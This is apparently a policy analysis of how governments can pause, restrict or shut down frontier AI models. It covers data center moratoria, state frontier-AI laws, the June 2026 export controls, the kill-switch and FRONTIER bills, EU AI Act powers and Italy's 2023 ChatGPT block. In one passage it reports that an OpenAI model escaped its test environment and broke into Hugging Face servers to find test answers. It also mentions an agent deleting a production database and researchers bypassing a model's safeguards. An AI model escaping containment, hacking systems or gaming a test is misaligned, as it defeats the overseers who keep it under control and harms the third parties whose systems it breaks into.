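A third possibility is that people who can't influence AI companies act against the part of the industry they can reach. Some organizers make this connection. Local Progress' *No Buildout For Billionaires* (2026), a guide for local officials, describes data centers as part of a "push to consolidate control over our economy, infrastructure, and daily life" by large technology companies, and argues that stricter permitting can change those companies' plans. Yet much of its case concerns water, electricity bills, pollution and tax breaks. Bernard, who follows the campaigns closely, writes that opposition to AI itself is a common motive for some activists but is almost absent from state bills.

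In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the same bill in the House in June. The bill uses data centers as leverage to get those laws passed. It doesn't show that people target data centers when they have no other power over AI, because members of Congress can already vote on AI laws directly.

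Voters mostly give local reasons for opposing data centers. Trapnell reports worries about water and electricity demand, noise, and land use, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility costs and pollution. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers, but that figure does not measure their reasons.

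Local governments have also paused large projects unrelated to AI. Moratorium Nation includes pauses on solar farms, wind farms and battery storage, and a few counties and cities in Washington State paused cryptocurrency mining in 2018. Like data centers, these projects take up land or strain the power supply, while many of the benefits go elsewhere. The older pauses suggest that data centers would have met resistance, though perhaps less, even if nobody feared AI.

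The stronger claim, that blocking AI rules leads to bans on data centers, also fits the evidence poorly. No federal statute blocked state AI laws in 2025 or 2026, and the state laws that existed didn't prevent restrictions on data centers. California, New York and Illinois all had laws on frontier developers, yet New York paused large data centers, Monterey Park, California, banned them, and at least ten places in Illinois had proposed moratoria by August. Towns have never had power over AI models, so that lack of power can't explain why restrictions surged in 2026, when the number of large projects was also rising fast.

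A better test would survey voters in places where worries about AI and about local effects both vary, ask about each separately, and check which answers predict their votes. Until someone does that, the evidence supports only the claim that fear of AI adds somewhat to opposition driven mainly by concerns about electricity, water and land.

### After a pause ends

In *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, Nicol Turner Lee and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a research group in Washington, object that pausing data center construction doesn't hold companies accountable for what they do. A pause leaves existing data centers running as before and sets no requirements for the AI models inside them.

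Data center bans have both socialist and libertarian critics. *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026), in the socialist magazine Jacobin, calls blocking data centers a "tempting shortcut" and argues for democratic control over how AI develops. The libertarian Cato Institute calls a moratorium a "misguided policy sledgehammer" that might leave the underlying disputes over energy and water unresolved.

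Defenders reply that a pause leads to rules. Moratorium Nation's FAQ states that permanent regulations replaced many of the listed moratoria within six to twelve months, and WilmerHale also describes many as transitional. In the April dataset, 50 of the 198 adopted moratoria were no longer in force. That figure includes moratoria that expired or that officials withdrew, as well as those that rules replaced, and it covers industries besides data centers.

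| Place | The pause | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Social Circle, Georgia | Temporary moratorium | The city passed regulations and let the pause lapse |
| Groton, Connecticut | One year, for data centers above 5,000 square feet | A ban on those above 12,500 square feet |
| Hill County, Texas | Two weeks | A development checklist, after a developer sued for $100 million |
| Edmond, Oklahoma | Temporary moratorium | The council extended it to June 30, 2027 |
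| Marshalltown, Iowa | Four months from August 2026 | The council was still debating rules in November |

Groton's permanent ban is milder than its pause was, because it exempts more buildings. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*, which supports restrictions, presents the town as an example of how a pause can lead to a ban. Hill County also adopted a milder rule, in its case because the developer sued, arguing that the county had no legal power to impose a moratorium. After the commissioners switched to the checklist, the developer dropped the suit in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees.

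New York's earlier fight over gas drilling is a rough comparison. Some towns there adopted a moratorium on fracking and later banned it. Those towns could not write their own drilling standards, so they had less to work on during a pause. Most places that have paused data centers can set conditions on them, so permanent bans should be less common there, unless voters or officials wanted a ban from the start.

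The length of a pause can be a compromise. In Memphis, an 18-month moratorium failed on a 6 to 6 council vote, and in October the council approved a 135-day one by 7 votes to 5. A shorter pause means less delay for projects the town would have accepted anyway, but it leaves less time to finish the rules. If a pause expires before the town has changed its code, data centers become a by-right use again wherever they were one before.

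## Powers to stop, limit or correct frontier AI models

To control an AI model directly, and not just the data centers, a government needs power over the company that runs the model. In December 2026, American states could make frontier developers publish safety plans and report accidents, and federal officials could ask developers to cooperate. The European Union had given the European Commission powers to correct, restrict or withdraw a model.

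### State laws on frontier developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts most of its duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and review it every year. Before releasing or modifying a frontier model, they must also report on its capabilities, intended uses and risk assessments, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. A developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger.

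California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and breaking a company's own published plan counts as a violation. If a company promises not to release any model that could help people build biological weapons and then releases one, California can fine the company but can't make it withdraw the model. The maximum fine for one violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a smaller share for a larger company.

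The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes how New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share much with California's law, including published plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. New York adds an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services and higher fines for repeat violations. Illinois adds yearly outside audits, starting in 2028. An auditor could find that a company has ignored its own plan, but none of the three laws lets an official cap a model's number of users, disable one of its capabilities or halt it.

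New York came close to adopting a power to stop unsafe frontier models. The bill that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to release a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to drop this ban and replace much of the bill with text like California's. The federal government had not taken the option away, so New York's leaders could have kept the ban or written a milder one, but they settled on disclosure.

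### The export controls of June 2026

The federal government began by inviting developers to give it access to certain frontier models up to 30 days before release, in an executive order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days, and the final order expressly rejected mandatory licensing, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). The order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate cybersecurity work, which is voluntary for companies, as Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reported.

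Ten days later the Commerce Department took the much harsher step of imposing export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's model Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find security flaws in software and demonstrate how to exploit them.

On paper this was a partial restriction, since Americans could keep using both models. But Anthropic suspended access for everyone, saying it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the controls later in June, and Anthropic put the models back online.

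Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, used the episode to argue for a new law. In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) wrote that the government had to improvise with a trade power because it had "nothing between 'do nothing' and a shutdown felt around the world". That describes the result fairly, but the law was only part of the problem. The department chose a measure short of a shutdown, and the company lacked the technical means to apply it. Even an agency with many legal options may therefore have to choose between doing nothing and a shutdown if companies haven't built the tools to carry out the others.

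### What the European Commission can do

The European Union's AI Act began to impose duties on developers of general-purpose models in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their developers must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

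The Commission can demand documents from a developer. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code. It can then request that the company meet a particular duty, reduce a risk about which an evaluation has raised serious concern, or restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Before making these requests, the Commission may hold talks with the company and turn its promises into binding commitments. The California DMV had no such option in 2023, when it persuaded Cruise to cut its fleet.

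The Act calls these measures requests, but ignoring one can lead to a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

| What an official can do | California | New York and Illinois, from January 2027 | US federal government | European Commission |
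|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get information | Published plans, incident reports | The same, plus audits in Illinois from 2028 | By asking | Demand documents, test the model |
| Fine the developer | Up to $1 million per violation | Yes | No frontier-specific fine | Up to 3 percent of turnover |
| Require a specified fix | No | No | No | Yes |
| Restrict a model | No | No | Only with powers meant for other purposes | Yes |
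| Withdraw a model | No | No | Only with powers meant for other purposes | Yes |

The Commission's powers apply only to models that companies put on the European market, so a developer in California could withdraw a model from Europe and keep using it internally. The Act also sets no emergency timetable for general-purpose models. Requesting documents, evaluating a model and holding talks suit a fault that does harm slowly, but could take too long for one that spreads in days.

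### The kill-switch bill

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks when one of them escaped the test environment and reached the internet. It broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to find the answers to its test. OpenAI said it was adding stronger protections for future training and testing. Under California's law, developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so OpenAI probably didn't have to report the escape on that ground.

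Days later Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Despite its name, the bill provides for a range of steps. Companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. When writing the detailed rules, the Department of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring finer tools, such as slowing a model, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability, and moving customers to an earlier version.

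After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take proportionate action. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, warn its users and confirm that it had obeyed, and the department would check by audit or inspection. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations.

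A covered incident includes any case in which a model outside testing pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Lieu describes an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April, which might well qualify. Regulators are unlikely to shut down a widely used model over one lost database, so a trigger this broad makes sense only if the department can also respond in milder ways.

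Yet the bill might not have covered the June episode that Lieu cites in its favor. The Secretary could give an order only after deciding that an incident "has occurred". Under the bill's definition, a method for getting around a model's safeguards isn't an incident until someone uses it to do enough harm, or the model itself gets out of control. The bill mentions "credible risk" only where it describes the tools that companies might have to build, not where it gives the Secretary power to issue orders.

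The July escape is also a borderline case, because the definition excludes anything that happens during structured testing. OpenAI could say that the break-in happened during a test, and the department could answer that the test ended when the model left its controlled environment. A clearer definition would fix this without changing the rest of the bill.

### The FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act

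The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act before any harm occurs, but only if the Secretary finds a present or impending catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| When | After a covered incident | On finding an imminent catastrophic risk |
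| What the order can do | Any proportionate action, from suspending accounts to shutdown | Restrict or suspend development, release or internal use |
| How long it lasts | No limit in the bill | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one, renewable on a new finding |
| How the company can object | Petition within 48 hours, then a federal appeals court | Expedited hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order, then the courts |
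| Maximum fine for disobeying | $20 million a day | $10 million a day per violation, and prosecution if willful |

A FRONTIER Act order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the company met them or the risk had passed. The kill-switch bill has no such rule. The FRONTIER Act would also normally give a company notice and a chance to fix the fault first, unless the danger left no time. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, a supportive commentary, highlights this emergency power as unique to the bill.

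Except in an emergency, the July version relies on information and ordinary penalties. Licensed assessors would report on the largest developers at least every six months and recommend corrective actions. They would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The loss-of-control category of incident doesn't require an injury, so the July escape would have been more likely to qualify than under California's law.

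*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would also let the US attorney general, or a state attorney general who has opted in, ask a court to order a developer to comply with the transparency section. Because that section requires large developers to follow their own safety plans, a judge might be able to block a release that violated a company's plan. This would be a middle option, though its strength would depend on how much the company had promised and on the minimum requirements Commerce set for such plans.

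Another clause bars large developers from building or running a frontier model unless they have registered. The fine for violating this ban is only $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, for companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI. An injunction would probably matter more to them.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the July version "a visibility bill at heart", now with "a big stick attached". The description fits the emergency power well. A serious but not catastrophic fault would lead to reports, recommendations and perhaps a lawsuit, but the Secretary could not order the company to fix it.

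Trahan's November revision would fill much of this gap by allowing corrective orders aimed at specific faults, though the agency's power will depend on the bill's wording. If the agency must prove a fault is nearly catastrophic before ordering a fix, it would have little more than the July power, but if it can act on any breach of a safety plan, its powers would resemble those of the California DMV under its 2026 rules.

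On November 19, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety plans and incident reports, let states adopt stricter rules, and punish violations with civil penalties. It would also create "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Beyer said the sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text. The announcement doesn't describe a power to order partial limits, which would fall between penalties and a stop.

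These bills could conflict. The July FRONTIER Act would make its emergency order the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress also passed the kill-switch bill, Homeland Security's power would overlap with Commerce's, and courts would have to decide which law prevailed. The FRONTIER Act would also make it harder for Commerce to repeat the June export controls, at least if it gave the same reason for them.

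### Who would carry out the orders

Graduated powers need more staff than a single stop power, because someone has to decide which limit fits the fault and check that it works. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, criticizes the bill's July version for containing almost nothing about the office that would license assessors, review incident reports and write the rules.

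The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a similar weakness in a proposal for mandatory pre-release testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if the center missed its deadline. The rule would therefore restrain companies only to the extent that the center had enough staff to keep up. The institute suggested that government assessment of the roughly five leading companies could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

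Lawmakers can choose what happens when an agency misses a deadline. Under the testing proposal, delay would favor the company. Under the kill-switch bill, the order would stay in place if the Secretary didn't answer a petition. Neither rule would make an understaffed agency competent, but the second would at least prevent a model from returning to use only because nobody had time to examine it.

Congress had enacted none of these powers by early December. House committees approved 11 AI bills during the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

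### Requests and lawsuits

Officials have asked companies to hold back without a law requiring it. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. It wanted them to leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Unreleased models at both companies had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards, but they did not announce a pause.

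The NSA has tried persuasion with researchers before. In the late 1970s it clashed with academics who wanted to publish cryptography research, and in 1981 a study group of scholars and officials recommended that authors voluntarily submit their papers to the agency for review.

The December request was narrower than any of the emergency orders in the bills, since it covered one field of research and not the companies' products. It also concerned work inside the companies, where the Commission has little reach. But because the request was informal, it gives the companies nothing to appeal, as with the Cruise fleet cut. Compliance is also harder for outsiders to check than in the Cruise case, because they can't see research the way they can see cars on a street.

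The two companies may also feel pressure to agree to a request, because they sell to the federal government and knew after June that it could take a model offline by other means.

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices. In their complaint, they cite warnings from the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

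A judge could order something other than what the plaintiffs asked for, such as a particular safety test or a ban on one kind of release. In principle, a court could therefore provide the intermediate measures that state law lacks, but the case faces several obstacles. Private plaintiffs can sue under California's unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property. Courts there sometimes decline cases that would require them to set complex economic policy, which they prefer to leave to legislatures and agencies. Even a successful suit would probably take years, which is too slow for an emergency.

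### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority had many mild powers when it acted against OpenAI. Under the European Union's privacy law, it could warn a company, reprimand it, order it to correct a specified fault by a deadline, restrict its use of data, or fine it. On March 30, 2023, it used an urgent procedure to order OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and didn't check users' ages. A software fault had also exposed some users' data that month.

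OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT throughout the country. In April the authority gave the company a list of corrections, including clearer notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check. OpenAI made enough of the changes for the service to return on April 28. The regulator therefore had middle options, but used them only after it had used its power to stop. In December 2024 the regulator also fined OpenAI €15 million, which the company said it would appeal.

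Privacy regulators in the other EU countries had the same powers as Italy's under the same law, but none of them took ChatGPT offline. They set up a joint task force instead. Italy's authority had already stopped the chatbot Replika in February 2023, and it acted against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025. Since the available options were the same, Italy's different response came from its regulator.

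The block probably harmed users, though less than one might expect. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the output of more than 8,000 software developers on GitHub. They found that output in Italy fell by about half in the first two business days after the block and then recovered. They also found that more people used tools to bypass such blocks, which partly explains the recovery and suggests that a national block does not fully prevent access.

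### The case for a simple stop

A single power to shut a model down has advantages. An official who has hours to decide doesn't need to work out which capability to disable. Anyone can check that a model is off, but it takes skilled testers to check that a company has disabled one ability. In the June episode, Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, so an order to block the dangerous requests with better safeguards might have relied on the kind of protection that had just failed.

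The value of adding milder steps depends on how much harm they prevent. Suppose a model might cause harm of 1,000. Shutting it down would prevent all of that harm but leave its users worse off by 100. Disabling one capability would prevent 80 percent of the harm and leave them worse off by 10.

An official who can only shut the model down does so when the chance of harm is above 10 percent. An official who can also disable the capability does that when the chance is between 1.25 and 45 percent, and shuts the model down only above 45 percent. At 8 percent, the first official does nothing and faces an expected loss of 80, while the second disables the capability and faces an expected loss of 26. At 20 percent, the first shuts the model down for a loss of 100, while the second disables the capability for an expected loss of 50.

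The difference also affects when officials act. Suppose evidence raises the estimated chance of harm by one percentage point a week, starting from 1 percent. The official with both options acts in the second week, while the one who can only shut the model down waits nine weeks longer, and the harm may happen before then.

But if disabling the capability prevents only 5 percent of the harm, the official never uses it. Below a 10 percent chance it isn't worth its cost, and above that a shutdown is better. A partial measure is worth having when the share of harm it prevents is larger than the ratio of its cost to that of a shutdown. Here it has to prevent more than 10 percent of the harm. As with a small trial, this is easy when harm grows with the number of users, but hard when one user could do most of the damage.

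A short stop also costs less than a long one. If a time limit cut the cost of a shutdown from 100 to 30, an official whose only option was a shutdown would act at a 3 percent chance of harm instead of 10, and the milder measure would have to prevent a third of the harm to be worthwhile. This is a good argument for the FRONTIER Act's 45-day limit on provisional orders. It also explains why the reluctance that leaves severe sanctions unused doesn't apply fully to emergency stops. The June controls ended within weeks, and Italy's block lasted four weeks. Revoking a robotaxi company's permit could destroy the company, so officials have more reason to avoid it.

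Those two stops are evidence against the claim that officials will never use a drastic power over AI, but they are weaker evidence about the future. If hospitals and electricity companies come to depend on a model, a shutdown will be far more disruptive than it was in 2023. The kill-switch bill would require Homeland Security to consider disruption to critical infrastructure and the possibility of switching to an earlier version. Switching could keep most of a service running while removing whatever was new and dangerous, provided the older version was safe.

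### Combining the two

A law can give a regulator graduated powers and still let it begin with the strictest. The risk is in requiring the regulator to rule out every milder step first. A court overturned most of the EPA's asbestos ban partly because the agency had not done so. The kill-switch bill requires orders to be proportionate, which might give companies a similar argument, though an order would stay in force while they asked the Secretary to reconsider. The FRONTIER Act addresses the problem by letting the Secretary issue a provisional order quickly and requiring a full written finding only for a longer one.

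Lieu wants the opposite order, with restrictions first and a shutdown only when nothing less will do. That order suits incidents such as a deleted database or a chatbot giving bad advice. For a fast-spreading attack, the Italian sequence of stopping the service, listing the faults and restoring it is probably safer. A law could let officials use either sequence by giving them the power to restrict and the power to stop, with a deadline for justifying a stop.

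Neither sequence works for a model whose weights are already public. Rep. Ted Lieu has said that the kill-switch bill as written would not affect such models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year*). Officials could still ask hosting companies to remove copies, but users could keep running those they had already downloaded. For these models, the important decision comes before release, when the developer can still restrict access or keep the weights private. The June executive order left that decision to developers.
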